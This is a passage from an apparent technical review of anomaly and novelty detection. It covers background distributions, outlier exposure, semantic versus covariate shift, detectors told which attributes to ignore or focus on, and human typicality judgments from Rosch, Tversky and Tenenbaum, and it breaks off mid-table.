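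A broader dataset may contain some normal cases, which looks like a flaw but does no harm in principle. Suppose a share *a* of the background consists of normal cases, with density *p*, and the rest has density *r*. The ratio is

$$\frac{p}{a\,p + (1-a)\,r} = \frac{1}{a + (1-a)\,r/p}$$

This score increases with *p/r*, so it ranks cases in the same order as a background without the normal ones. The overlap only caps the score at 1/*a*. The rest of the collection matters more. In Arbital's burrito problem, a background of other restaurant dishes would make a poisoned burrito look normal, since it is far more like a burrito than like soup. A background of burritos with random substances added would have a better chance of exposing the poison, but only if the features include a chemical measurement that detects it.

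### Noise and photographs as negative examples

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced outlier exposure, which trains a detector using real outside data as stand-in anomalies. For images, this data can be random photographs from the internet, which are nearly unlimited and few of which show whatever counts as normal. A plain classifier trained to separate the normal images from these photographs estimates a density ratio, with the distribution of the photographs as μ.

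Uniform noise would be the more traditional choice of μ. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* that it is ineffective in high-dimensional spaces, because filling them would take an enormous number of noise images. In uniform noise, neighbouring colour values differ by a third of the full range on average, so every noise image looks like television static. A classifier can separate ships from static just by checking whether an image is smooth, and it would then accept a dog as a ship. With unlimited noise, the classifier would learn the density of ship pictures, but density is the score that ranked house numbers above CIFAR-10 images.

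The theory gives an idea of how slow this learning can be. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on their classifier's excess error that shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, like

$$n^{-\alpha(\beta+1)/(d+\alpha(\beta+2))}$$

where *n* is the smaller of the numbers of real and artificial cases, *d* is the number of features, α measures how smooth the density is, and β measures how rarely cases fall near the boundary. Their network-traffic data have 119 features. With α and β both equal to 1, halving the bound would take about 2<sup>61</sup> times as many cases. This is a worst-case rate, and their classifier's accuracy levelled off with the data they had. But it explains why a background that works well in two dimensions may be of little use for photographs.

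For the one-class version of CIFAR-10, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues took their negatives from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the internet. A plain classifier reached an average AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 90.1% for the best of the listed methods that used no outliers. In the same kind of test on 30 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier reached 97.7%, while the best earlier method, which also used outliers, had reached 85.7%. The classifier needed only 64 random photographs as negatives to beat that method.

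The researchers attribute this to the many scales of detail in a photograph, from fine texture to overall layout, which may make each photograph informative about several ways of being abnormal. Performance fell quickly when they blurred the outlier photographs. The outliers didn't have to be varied. A classifier trained to tell cars from beavers also did well at telling cars from the other CIFAR-10 categories, none of which includes beavers.

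These are strong results for a background of photographs, but the benchmarks suit that background unusually well. CIFAR-10 is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images. The researchers removed the CIFAR images from the background, so the classifier never saw the test categories as labelled anomalies, but the anomalies and the background still came from the same source. The assumption that anomalies resemble the rest of the collection was therefore nearly true by construction.

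*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by many of the same researchers, compared the classifier with a stronger earlier method, which had an AUROC of 91.6% on ImageNet without outliers. The classifier beat it with about 256 random photographs as outliers. The researchers also searched for the best and worst *single* outlier image for each normal category. On ten ImageNet categories, the classifier's average AUROC was 75.5% with the best images and 26.3%, far worse than chance, with the worst. The normal examples were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from one outlier image per category. Nobody could choose the best image this way in practice, because the search used the test results.

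Photographs of everyday things were much less useful for industrial inspection. On MVTec-AD, a set of images of products such as screws and bottles with small defects, the classifier reached about 66%. A related method that also pulls the normal examples into a compact cluster reached about 70%, and the best method at the time reached about 99%. Liznerski and colleagues note that a picture of a cat is little help in training a detector to find damaged screws. Several leading methods on this dataset instead use synthetic defects as negatives, a background chosen to resemble the expected anomalies.

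Liznerski and colleagues stated a background in words. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to compare each test image with two captions, one naming the normal category, such as "a photo of a ship", and the other reading "a photo of something". Without training on the benchmark's images, this method reached 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet, but only 59% on handwritten digits. The word "something" can serve as a background only because CLIP had already learned from 400 million captioned images.

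### Whether anyone can say how anomalies are distributed

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how anomalies are distributed. Anything that isn't normal is an anomaly, and the most important ones may be new. A criminal who designs a cyberattack to evade detection will avoid the patterns in any published background distribution. In their 2020 review, Ruff and colleagues likewise say that known anomalies rarely represent the rest. If people could write down the distribution of anomalies, they could train an ordinary classifier and wouldn't need novelty detection.

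The reply is that every density method already makes such an assumption. Steinwart and colleagues list kernel density estimation, mixtures of bell curves and nearest-neighbour density estimates as methods that implicitly use a uniform reference. The one-class support vector machine is trained without an explicit reference, but with enough data and suitable settings it also finds density level sets relative to ordinary volume. Ruff and colleagues call the uniform assumption a "default uninformative prior", meaning a starting assumption for someone who knows nothing about the anomalies.

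Zhou and colleagues defend this default, a uniform reference, as the simplest and least biased option. They say that their synthetic anomalies don't need to resemble real ones, because their purpose is to help the network find the boundary of the normal data. However, the network finds the boundary where *h* = ρ, which depends on the reference even with unlimited data. A uniform reference is also unbiased only on a particular scale. Between 1 and 100, it puts 91% of the anomalies above 10, while a log-uniform reference puts half of them there. Someone who knows nothing about the anomalies has no reason to prefer the first figure.

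An anomaly detector can't be guaranteed to work without some restriction on what the anomalies can be. Le Lan and Dinh cite a result by Zhang and colleagues that no test can beat random chance against every possible outlier distribution. Suppose a detector rejects 5% of normal cases. Unless it rejects at random, it rejects some kinds of case less than 5% of the time, and if the anomalies are all of those kinds, it will catch fewer of them than random rejection would.

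The reply shows that leaving the background unstated isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that a stated background will be a good one. Steinwart and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, the user's choice of μ and ρ defines what counts as an anomaly, so it can't be wrong about the anomalies, though it may be unhelpful. In the second, each case already has a true label that the user can't see, such as whether a network connection is an intrusion, so the choice can be wrong. If *Q* is the mixture of normal and hostile traffic, setting μ to the true distribution of intrusions and ρ to twice their share of the traffic gives the best possible classifier, but without labels the user has to guess both.

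A wrong guess causes an error that more unlabelled data can't remove. In the earlier example, rejecting values below 10.7 was the best possible rule against the log-uniform reference. If the real faults all lie between 95 and 100, the rule misses them all, but its measured error is still 23%. Steinwart and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of grading anomaly detectors on datasets with hidden labels, because the grade partly depends on how well the assumed background happens to match that dataset.

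The objection is therefore strongest where the labels are real and the anomalies are new, as with cyberattacks. It is weaker where people have relevant experience. Ruff and colleagues suggest modelling the typical ways a machine fails, or the known disorders in a medical test. Such knowledge can supplement the default instead of replacing it. Liznerski and colleagues found that the method that also keeps normal examples in a compact cluster did better than the plain classifier when fewer than about 32 outlier images were available, or when those images had little to do with the task.

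Someone who can't decide between two backgrounds can also mix them. If μ is half μ<sub>1</sub> and half μ<sub>2</sub>, its density is at least half that of each, so *h* is at most twice the ratio under either one alone. Any case with a ratio of ρ/2 or less under either background is therefore anomalous under the mixture. With ρ at 0.5, an equal mix of the uniform and log-uniform references makes values below about 7.2 anomalous, compared with 10.7 for the log-uniform reference alone. The mixture is less sensitive to each kind of anomaly but gives some protection against both, and the user still has to choose the backgrounds and their weights.

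## The view that the purpose decides which differences count

An obvious way to choose a background or a set of features is by what the detector is for. In Goodman's check-in example, the pilot's job made weight the property that mattered. Some machine-learning researchers likewise hold that a novelty detector's task determines which differences count, and that a good detector ignores the rest.

### Semantic and covariate shift

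Researchers often distinguish two ways new cases can differ from the training data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define them for a classifier that predicts a label *y* from an image *x*. In semantic shift, new kinds of thing appear whose labels never occur in training. In covariate shift, known kinds of thing look different, so the distribution of images *p(x)* changes while *p(y|x)*, the probability of each label for a given image, stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

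A nuisance variable is a property whose variation should not count towards novelty for a given purpose. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows. The shape of the head identifies a cow in any setting, but the grass behind it is a nuisance because cows often, but not always, stand on grass.

Both kinds of shift depend on a list of labels, and the labels come from the task. Suppose a detector trained on photographs of boots receives a sketch of a boot. For a user who sorts shoes by type, the sketch is a familiar thing in a new style, which is covariate shift, but for a user who separates photographs from drawings, it belongs to a new category, which is semantic shift. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem with a classifier trained on images of dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to a new category if the labels are "dog"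 and "vehicle", but it is an unusual example of a known category if the same images are labelled "animal" and "vehicle".

Safety engineers write down part of the purpose as an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Hodge and colleagues place a Chinese traffic sign outside the domain of a self-driving car built for Europe. They place a rare European sign that the car's model failed to learn inside the domain. Both signs are unfamiliar to the model, but its developers had committed to covering only the second.

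### Detection without a context

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that anomaly detection without a stated context is too broad to be meaningful. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but the odd surroundings shouldn't make a system that recognizes objects less confident that the bed is a bed. Photographs can vary in so many ways that most differences between them are irrelevant to any one task.

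Ahmed and Courville's experiments suggest that the usual benchmarks give detectors high scores for noticing irrelevant differences. These benchmarks train a detector on CIFAR-10 and use images from a different dataset as the anomalies. Ahmed and Courville tested a deliberately crude detector, a mixture of three bell curves fitted to the colours of individual pixels, so it had no information about shapes. They scored it by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged cases that are real anomalies, averaged over thresholds. It scored between 97% and 99.8% on four of five standard tests, and 58% on the fifth.

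They then removed one of CIFAR-10's ten categories from the training data and used it as the anomaly, repeating this for each category. The crude detector scored 11%, when random guessing would give about 10%. An ordinary classifier that treated low confidence as a sign of novelty averaged 35%. Also training the classifier to recognize how far an image had been rotated raised the average to 40%. Finer distinctions were harder: when one of six kinds of spider was held out, the ordinary classifier scored 21% against a chance level of 17%, and the rotation task added less than two points.

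Even categories from a single dataset can differ in irrelevant ways. Ahmed and Courville point out that ringneck snakes are small, so they usually appear in someone's hand, and that race cars usually appear on race tracks. A detector could flag the hand or the track instead of the snake or the car.

Ahmed and Courville also say that systems should tolerate shifts in non-semantic factors, such as camera artefacts. This is sensible for recognizing objects, but Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and unexpectedly heavy fog among the covariate shifts that matter for the safety of autonomous systems. Their disagreement supports the more general claim that context decides which differences count, and means that no fixed list of "semantic" differences works for every task.

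### What existing detectors respond to

Yang and colleagues built a test set, also called ImageNet-OOD, to separate the two kinds of shift. The known categories are the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, the most commonly used part of ImageNet. The new ones come from the rest of ImageNet, so the photographs are similar in style. The researchers removed every category that contains a known one or falls under it, along with all living things, whose labels overlap in inconsistent ways. They then spent 20 hours choosing categories that people could tell apart from the known ones, since human labellers confuse violins with violas, for example. The finished set contains 31,807 images in 637 categories.

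One study tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The baseline uses only the classifier's confidence in its top label. It had an AUROC of 79.8% for telling new categories from known ones, and the best of the eight newer detectors reached 80.7%. On an earlier test set, whose images came from a different source, the best newer detector had beaten the baseline by 5.5 points. Much of that lead may have come from the difference in source.

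The researchers also compared sketches of known things with photographs of new things. Someone looking for new kinds of thing would want the photographs to score as more novel, giving an AUROC near 100%. Every detector scored below 50%, from 46% for the baseline to 26% for a nearest-neighbour method, which means the sketches usually scored as more novel.

Some of this sensitivity exists before training. In networks with random weights, detectors rated blurry images as novel and noisy ones as normal, but their detection of new categories was near chance.

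The best detector also depends on what the user wants to catch. Some users care only about the classifier's mistakes, so a known dog that the classifier mislabels should count as an anomaly. For that purpose, the simple baseline beat every newer detector, with 86.9% on ImageNet-OOD against 84.8% for the runner-up. The later critique *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes a similar complaint about classifier-based detectors in general.

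### Telling a detector what to ignore

In training data, a nuisance feature can correlate closely with the labels, as when nearly every cow stands on grass. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) reports that detection gets much worse as such correlations strengthen. In *Red PANDA*, Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) address a related problem by letting the operator specify the nuisance feature.

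Their example is a system that looks for traffic violations in video. Suppose that all the taxi drivers in the training data are women and all the bus drivers are men. A woman driving a bus lawfully is then a new combination, so an ordinary detector is likely to flag her. Red PANDA tries to prevent this in four steps:

1. The operator labels each normal training image with its value *n* of the nuisance attribute, here the driver's gender. The operator doesn't label any violations or say which attributes matter. Existing software can often supply the labels. In one test, CLIP identified images as photographs or sketches with 99.97% accuracy.
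2. A network *f*, already trained to recognize objects, turns each image into a code. Further training minimizes a contrastive loss, which pushes apart the codes of images that share a nuisance value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \log \sum_{i,j:\; n_i = n_j} e^{\,\text{sim}(f(x_i),\, f(x_j))}$$

The loss compares women only with women and men only with men. The codes of each group tend to spread evenly over the same sphere, so the two groups have similar distributions and the codes reveal little about gender.

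3. A second network *G* has to rebuild each image from its code and its nuisance label, with a penalty ℓ for differences from the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_i \ell\big(x_i,\; G(f(x_i), n_i)\big)$$

   Since the label already supplies the gender, the code only has to carry everything else. This discourages the first network from discarding useful information.

4. The novelty score of a new image is the distance from its code to the nearest codes of normal images.

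To test the method, Cohen and colleagues removed some combinations from the training data, such as one car model seen from one angle. They call these cases pseudo-anomalies because only their combination with the nuisance is new. A good detector should score them like familiar cases, which gives an AUROC of 50%, and should score true anomalies higher. The table compares Red PANDA with a detector that applies nearest neighbours to an ordinary pretrained network.

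| Test (attribute to ignore) | Pseudo-anomalies against familiar cases: ordinary | Red PANDA | True anomalies against pseudo-anomalies: ordinary | Red PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (camera angle) | 56.4% | 50.6% | 91.6% | 98.0% |
| Toy figures (camera direction) | 81.9% | 58.1% | 76.8% | 94.3% |
| Shoes (photograph or sketch) | 63.1% | 71.1% | 45.5% | 71.9% |

Red PANDA works well on the first two tests, which use artificial or carefully controlled images. On the shoes, it separates slippers, the true anomalies, from the pseudo-anomalies far better than the ordinary detector. But it also flags the pseudo-anomalies more readily than before.

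The shoe test may be harder because the training photographs included no sandals and the training sketches no boots. Cohen and colleagues warn that the method works only if the relevant attributes are distributed similarly for each nuisance value. Their bus example violates this condition. If every woman in the data drives a taxi and every man drives a bus, giving the two groups the same distribution of codes could match taxis with buses. The detector might then stop flagging a woman driving a bus partly because it no longer distinguishes the vehicles, and it could miss a taxi driving illegally in a bus lane.

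Naming a nuisance also leaves most of the representation undecided. Removing gender, for example, doesn't determine how much an unusual speed should count compared with an unusual parking place. In Red PANDA, the weighting of the remaining differences comes largely from the pretrained network, which tends to emphasize the main object in the middle of a picture.

### Stating the purpose in words

Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*, let users describe the relevant attribute in words. Their method, LAFT, uses CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. To make a detector focus on digits, the user supplies phrases that name digits and other numbers. LAFT subtracts the vectors of these phrases from one another in pairs and finds the main directions *c*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *c<sub>d</sub>* in which they differ.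 It then replaces each image's vector *v* with its projection onto those directions:

$$v_{\text{focus}} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \langle v, c_k\rangle\, c_k, \qquad v_{\text{ignore}} = v - \sum_{k=1}^{d} \langle v, c_k\rangle\, c_k$$

The second formula instead removes an attribute, using phrases that name the attribute's values. A nearest-neighbour detector then scores the new vectors without further training.

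One test used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red, green and blue. The normal examples were red digits from 0 to 4, and the detector had to flag the digits 5 to 9 whatever their colour. In Waterbirds, the normal examples were waterbirds in front of water, and the anomalies were landbirds in front of any background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the normal examples had blond hair and no glasses. The table gives the AUROC for each target.

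| Target attribute | No guidance | Focus on the target | Ignore colour or background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (Colored MNIST) | 92.4% | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Type of bird (Waterbirds) | 82.3% | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 83.3% | 95.0% | – |
| Glasses (CelebA) | 83.0% | 98.1% | – |

The AUROC was still 96.2% when the phrases named only the normal digits, so users didn't have to anticipate the anomalies. The number of directions matters more, and without labelled anomalies users have to guess it. With only two directions, the AUROC for digits fell to 80.3%, worse than with no guidance.

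Other detectors that accept text use it much less. Samele, Lomurno and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection*, tested three of them on photographs of industrial products. The benchmark, TGAD, first varies the prompt while keeping the images the same. AnomalyGPT had an AUROC of 97.4% with the original prompt, with a paraphrase, and without the list of possible defects. Its AUROC fell to 82.6% only when the prompt no longer named the object. The other two detectors hardly responded to the prompt.

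TGAD then instructs models to inspect one part, such as the grey wire in a cable. When all the normal images were free of defects, AnomalyGPT scored 90.3%. When the normal images also included products with defects in other parts, which the instruction implied the model should ignore, its score fell to 66.3%. LogSAD's score fell from 97.6% to 73.0%, and AA-CLIP's from 79.1% to 64.7%.

Samele and colleagues tried to fix LogSAD by masking everything outside the named part. This reduced the drop from 24.6 points to 8.5, but mainly by lowering the starting score to 73.6%, and the final score of 65.1% was worse than without the mask. The mask did help when the instruction covered three parts, raising the final score from 91.8% to 95.0%. General-purpose vision-language models may follow such instructions better, but the benchmark leaves them out because they don't produce the defect maps it grades.

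Basaran, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, explain why words can have so little effect in one common design. These detectors turn a description of normal appearance and one of abnormal appearance into fixed vectors *a<sub>N</sub>* and *a<sub>A</sub>*. A trainable component, the adapter, turns each patch of an image into a vector *u* of length 1. The probability that the patch is abnormal is

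$$\sigma\big(\tau\,\langle u,\; a_A - a_N\rangle\big)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability and τ is a scale factor. The descriptions enter only through the difference *a<sub>A</sub>* − *a<sub>N</sub>*. If someone replaces them with random vectors whose difference has the same length, a retrained adapter can rotate all its outputs to match the new direction. Every patch can then get the same probability as before. Basaran and colleagues prove that this holds for any adapter flexible enough to make the rotation.

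In the experiments on medical images, the mismatched prompts described a different kind of scan, so brain scans might be paired with descriptions of liver scans. With 16 normal and 16 abnormal training images, the average AUROC was 96.3% with the correct prompts, 96.1% with mismatched ones and 96.3% with random vectors. With 16 normal images and artificial anomalies, the figures were 83.4%, 83.2% and 83.6%. The purpose must therefore affect these detectors mainly through the anomalies used in training.

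The proof doesn't apply to LAFT, which has no adapter to retrain, so its phrases directly change the distances between images. LogSAD also needs no training, but its prompts had no effect in TGAD's first test. The prompts only select the region to inspect, and every prompt selected the whole image.

### Anomalies that nobody foresaw

An instruction to ignore an attribute may hide an anomaly that matters, since anomalies are often unforeseen. Cohen and colleagues accept that operators usually can't list the relevant attributes in advance, but say they can often name some irrelevant ones. A traffic controller can't describe every form of bad driving but knows that a driver's gender is irrelevant to it, which is a good argument for ignoring gender. Cohen and colleagues add that operators may have legal or moral reasons to exclude an attribute, and those reasons could apply even if the attribute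 had some predictive value.

For other attributes, the argument assumes that the nuisance never affects whether a case is anomalous. A factory that ignores changes in lighting, for example, might miss a failing lamp. Yun and colleagues measured this kind of loss on Colored MNIST, where the AUROC for unfamiliar colours fell from 81.1% without guidance to 60.2% when LAFT ignored colour and to 52.7%, close to chance, when it focused on digits. This drop is what the user asked for, but it would be a serious loss if colour turned out to indicate a fault.

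Focusing on an attribute is riskier than ignoring one. An instruction to ignore the background still lets a detector respond to an injured bird or an unknown object, while an instruction to focus on the type of bird may make it miss both. Yet focusing produced most of LAFT's improvement on Waterbirds, 13.3 points compared with 2.5 for ignoring the background. The test can't measure whether focusing makes a detector miss other differences, because it scores detectors only on differences the researchers had named in advance.

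People can also state the right purpose and still choose the wrong features. In Arbital's burrito problem, the purpose is to make food that is safe to eat. Someone might reasonably tell the system to ignore molecular differences, since no two burritos have the same molecules, but the system would then miss botulinum toxin. The purpose makes the toxin relevant, but only someone who knows about toxins can tell the system to check for it.

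A detector can reduce the risk by reporting what kind of difference it has found instead of suppressing it. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that a single novelty score can't do this reliably, because different kinds of shift can produce the same distribution of scores. They instead take several measurements while a diffusion model gradually removes noise from a case. This method detects unfamiliar data about as well as the best existing methods or better, and also classifies the type of shift.

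A traffic controller could use such a system to send unusual driving to an officer and only log other differences for later review. Keeping more differences has drawbacks, since the false alarms return if someone has to check the whole log, and overly expressive features can make detection worse, according to a no-free-lunch result that Yun and colleagues cite. But if buses start to go missing, the controller can search the log for unfamiliar drivers. A detector trained to ignore the driver's appearance would not have recorded them.

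## The view that human judgments of typicality set the standard

People who supply examples of a concept usually know roughly what they mean by it, and can judge how well a new case fits without stating a rule. A traffic controller who can't list every form of bad driving, for example, can often see that a manoeuvre looks odd. This suggests that a concept learned from people should exclude whatever people find atypical. Tiny molecular smiley faces may satisfy a simple rule for smiling faces, but few people would call them good examples.

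### Typicality ratings and family resemblance

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well members of everyday categories fitted their idea or image of the category. In a later version of the task, raters were told that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese a less doggy one, regardless of which breed they would rather own. They didn't have to explain their ratings. Among 20 items of furniture, chair ranked first and telephone last.

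Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, investigated what makes an item typical. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 items, 20 from each of six categories. They then weighted each attribute *a* by *n<sub>a</sub>*, the number of items in the category that had it, and scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes:

$$\text{family resemblance}(x) = \sum_{a \,\in\, x} n_a$$

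If 12 of the 20 vehicles have wheels and two have wings, having wheels adds 12 to a vehicle's score and having wings adds 2. The rank correlation between these scores and the typicality ratings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. No category had more than one attribute that all 20 members shared. But the five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two.

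Typicality also depends on the neighbouring categories. In two further experiments, people learned to sort strings of letters and digits into two categories, then ranked the six strings in each from 1 (least typical) to 6 (most typical). When the strings in one category overlapped equally with each other and shared no characters with the other category, people ranked them about equally typical, with average ranks between 3.4 and 3.7. Other participants learned the same strings alongside a category that used some of the same characters. The strings that overlapped least with that category then had an average rank of 5.3, and those that overlapped most averaged 1.8. Like a density ratio, human typicality can therefore change with the comparison category while the examples stay the same.

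There are two good reasons to use these judgments as a standard. First, they reflect real regularities. Rosch argued that categories provide the most information for the least mental effort, and that attributes in the perceived world come in clusters instead of arbitrary combinations. Second, people agree about clear cases. *Natural categories* (1978) describes an experiment in which 30 students decided, in two sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about highly typical members and unrelated items. They disagreed about items in between, such as whether bookends are furniture, and often changed their minds about them. A system that produced only highly typical cases would avoid most of these disputes.

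### Tversky's contrast model

People can't rate every possible case, so a detector needs a model of their judgments. Distance in a feature space is the usual choice, but Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human similarity doesn't behave like a distance. His alternative, the contrast model, describes objects *a* and *b* by their sets of features, *A* and *B*. The similarity of *a* to *b* is

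$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

The first term covers the features that *a* and *b* share, the second those that only *a* has, and the third those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and the weights θ, α and β depend on the task. Tversky computes an object's typicality by contrasting it in the same way with all the members of its category. Rosch and Mervis's score is close to the special case in which only shared features count.

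A distance must be the same in both directions, but the contrast model allows the similarity of *a* to *b* to differ from that of *b* to *a*. Tversky suggests that people judging how similar *a* is to *b* concentrate on *a*, which makes α larger than β. Suppose North Korea and China share features worth 4, North Korea's other features are worth 2, and China's are worth 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 1.2, and that of China to North Korea is 4 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −1.2.

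Tversky's experiments support the predicted direction. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse. Other students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries and on average gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first. In a task with briefly flashed letters, people mistook a letter for a standard that contained all its lines, as E contains F, 17.1% of the time, compared with 12.4% when the standard was the simpler letter. These differences are consistent but modest, and later experiments found asymmetric ratings only under fairly narrow conditions.

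Distances must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which requires that going from *a* to *c* directly is never longer than going through *b*. Tversky adapts an example from the philosopher and psychologist William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky notes that such examples don't necessarily refute the inequality. Rankings of dissimilarity alone can't show a violation. For example, dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 5 violate the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it and keep the same order.

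Context is a more serious problem for a fixed distance. Tversky asked which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky proposed that people group the countries first and then give more weight to the features that define the groups. In his account, people first pair Hungary with Poland as eastern countries, which leaves Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaces Poland, they pair Sweden with Norway as Nordic countries, which leaves Austria with Hungary.

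Similarity and difference aren't always opposites either. In one comparison, 67% of one group of students judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, while 70% of another group judged the two Germanys more different from each other. The students knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more shared features and more distinctive ones. A detector trained on answers to "how similar is this?" might therefore rank cases differently from one trained on answers to "how different is this?"

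### Methods that assume a distance

Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance and the distance defined by a Gaussian kernel are all symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality. Because they are symmetric, no choice of weights or kernel width can make them reproduce an asymmetric judgment. A nearest-neighbour detector can easily use Tversky's formula instead, because it always compares the new case to the stored examples and never the reverse. With α larger than β, an extra feature in the new case reduces its similarity to the stored examples more than a missing one does. This would be sensible for burritos, since an unexpected substance is usually more worrying than missing cheese.

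Other methods depend more heavily on the assumption. Some fast search programs use the triangle inequality to skip examples that must be far away, so they can miss the most similar example if the inequality fails. A clustering method that links each case to its nearest neighbours could put Jamaica and Russia in the same group because both are close to Cuba. Context effects are even harder to reproduce, because the distance between Austria and Sweden would have to depend on which other countries are on the list.

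Distances can still be good approximations. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2003) reviews the evidence for psychologist Roger Shepard's law that the probability of confusing two things falls exponentially with the distance between them in a mental space. The law fits data on speech sounds, circle sizes and colours, as well as pigeons' confusions of colours. Chater and Vitányi accept that confusions are often asymmetric, but suspect that this is because details blur in memory. That could explain asymmetries for misremembered shapes, but it is less convincing for ratings of countries whose names are on the page. Rosch and Mervis also found that the items with the highest family resemblance lay nearest the centre of a spatial map built from people's similarity ratings, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95.

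The contrast model needs someone to supply the features. *On the similarity of features* argues that people identify features by judging similarity in the first place, so nobody can define them in advance or independently of context. The model's predictions also depend on how the features are weighted. Tversky had 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles, then used the lists to predict another group's similarity ratings. Counting shared and distinctive features gave a correlation of 0.72, and weighting each feature by how many people mentioned it raised the correlation to 0.87. The model describes how people combine features once they have them, but it leaves open Goodman's question of which features to count.

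### The size principle

The contrast model compares pairs of objects, but a conservative concept has to generalize from a whole set of examples. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, models how people do this. The learner starts with a list of possible rules, each with a prior probability *P(h)* that reflects how natural the rule seems. If the examples are random draws from the true concept, a rule with |*h*| members gives each of them a probability of 1/|*h*|. After *n* examples *X* that all satisfy the rule,

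$$P(h \mid X) \propto \frac{P(h)}{|h|^n}$$

Any rule that excludes one of the examples has a probability of zero. Among the remaining rules, the examples are stronger evidence for smaller ones. If a large rule were correct, it would be a coincidence that all the examples fell in a small part of it, and that coincidence becomes less believable with every example. This is the size principle, which Tenenbaum later developed with Thomas Griffiths.

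In Arbital's guessing game, the examples were 3, 5, 13 and 19. If the concept contains only whole numbers from 1 to 100, "all odd numbers" has 50 members and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" has nine, so the data favour the second by (50/9)<sup>4</sup>, or about 950 to 1. They favour "primes from 3 to 19", which has seven members, over "odd numbers from 3 to 19" by (9/7)<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.7 to 1. The prime rule is therefore more probable if its prior probability is more than 1/2.7 of the other's, which determines how much extra complexity is justified in narrowing the concept from nine numbers to seven. The data favour the bare list of four numbers over the prime rule by another 9.4 to 1, so only a low prior can stop the learner from memorizing the examples.

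To judge a new number, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the rules that include it. If the only candidate rules are "odd", "odd from 3 to 19" and "prime from 3 to 19", and they have equal priors, then 7 certainly belongs, 9 belongs with probability 27%, and 21 belongs with probability 0.03%. One minus this probability could serve as a novelty score.

Tenenbaum tested the model on eight people who saw examples of number concepts between 1 and 100. After seeing only 16, they rated most numbers about equally likely to belong. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted almost only powers of two. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers of about that size. The model's predictions fitted the judgments closely, with an *R*² of 0.91. A learner that always chose the narrowest rule on the list that fit the examples scored 0.47. Tenenbaum calls this learner "too conservative"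 for cases like the single example 16 and the group of numbers near 20. People's concepts are therefore often wider than the narrowest rule that fits.

Later evidence shows limits to how well the principle describes people. Spencer, Perone and colleagues found that people generalized narrowly from several examples of one specific kind only if they saw the examples at the same time. Showing six examples instead of three did not change this. In *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (2019), Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues found that the effect of more examples depended on the task and on how people thought the examples had been chosen. Tenenbaum and Griffiths also suggested that similarity judgments may depend on this kind of generalization, but Dedre Gentner replied that their formula predicts asymmetries opposite to those usually found.

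### What the size of a rule assumes

The figure of 950 to 1 assumes that every number from 1 to 100 is equally likely to serve as an example. If the range runs to 1,000, there are 500 odd numbers, and the same four examples favour "odd from 3 to 19" over "odd" by about 9.5 million to 1. More generally, if μ(*x*) is the weight of number *x* and μ(*h*) is the total weight of a rule's members, then

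$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{\mu(x_1)\,\mu(x_2)\cdots\mu(x_n)}{\mu(h)^n}$$

The numerator is the same for every rule that fits, so μ(*h*) replaces |*h*|. This μ is a reference measure, like those in the earlier sections. Suppose people choosing examples think of each number up to 20 ten times as often as each larger one. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Rule | Members | Support relative to "odd, 3 to 19" | Weighted size | Support relative to "odd, 3 to 19" |
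|---|---|---|---|---|
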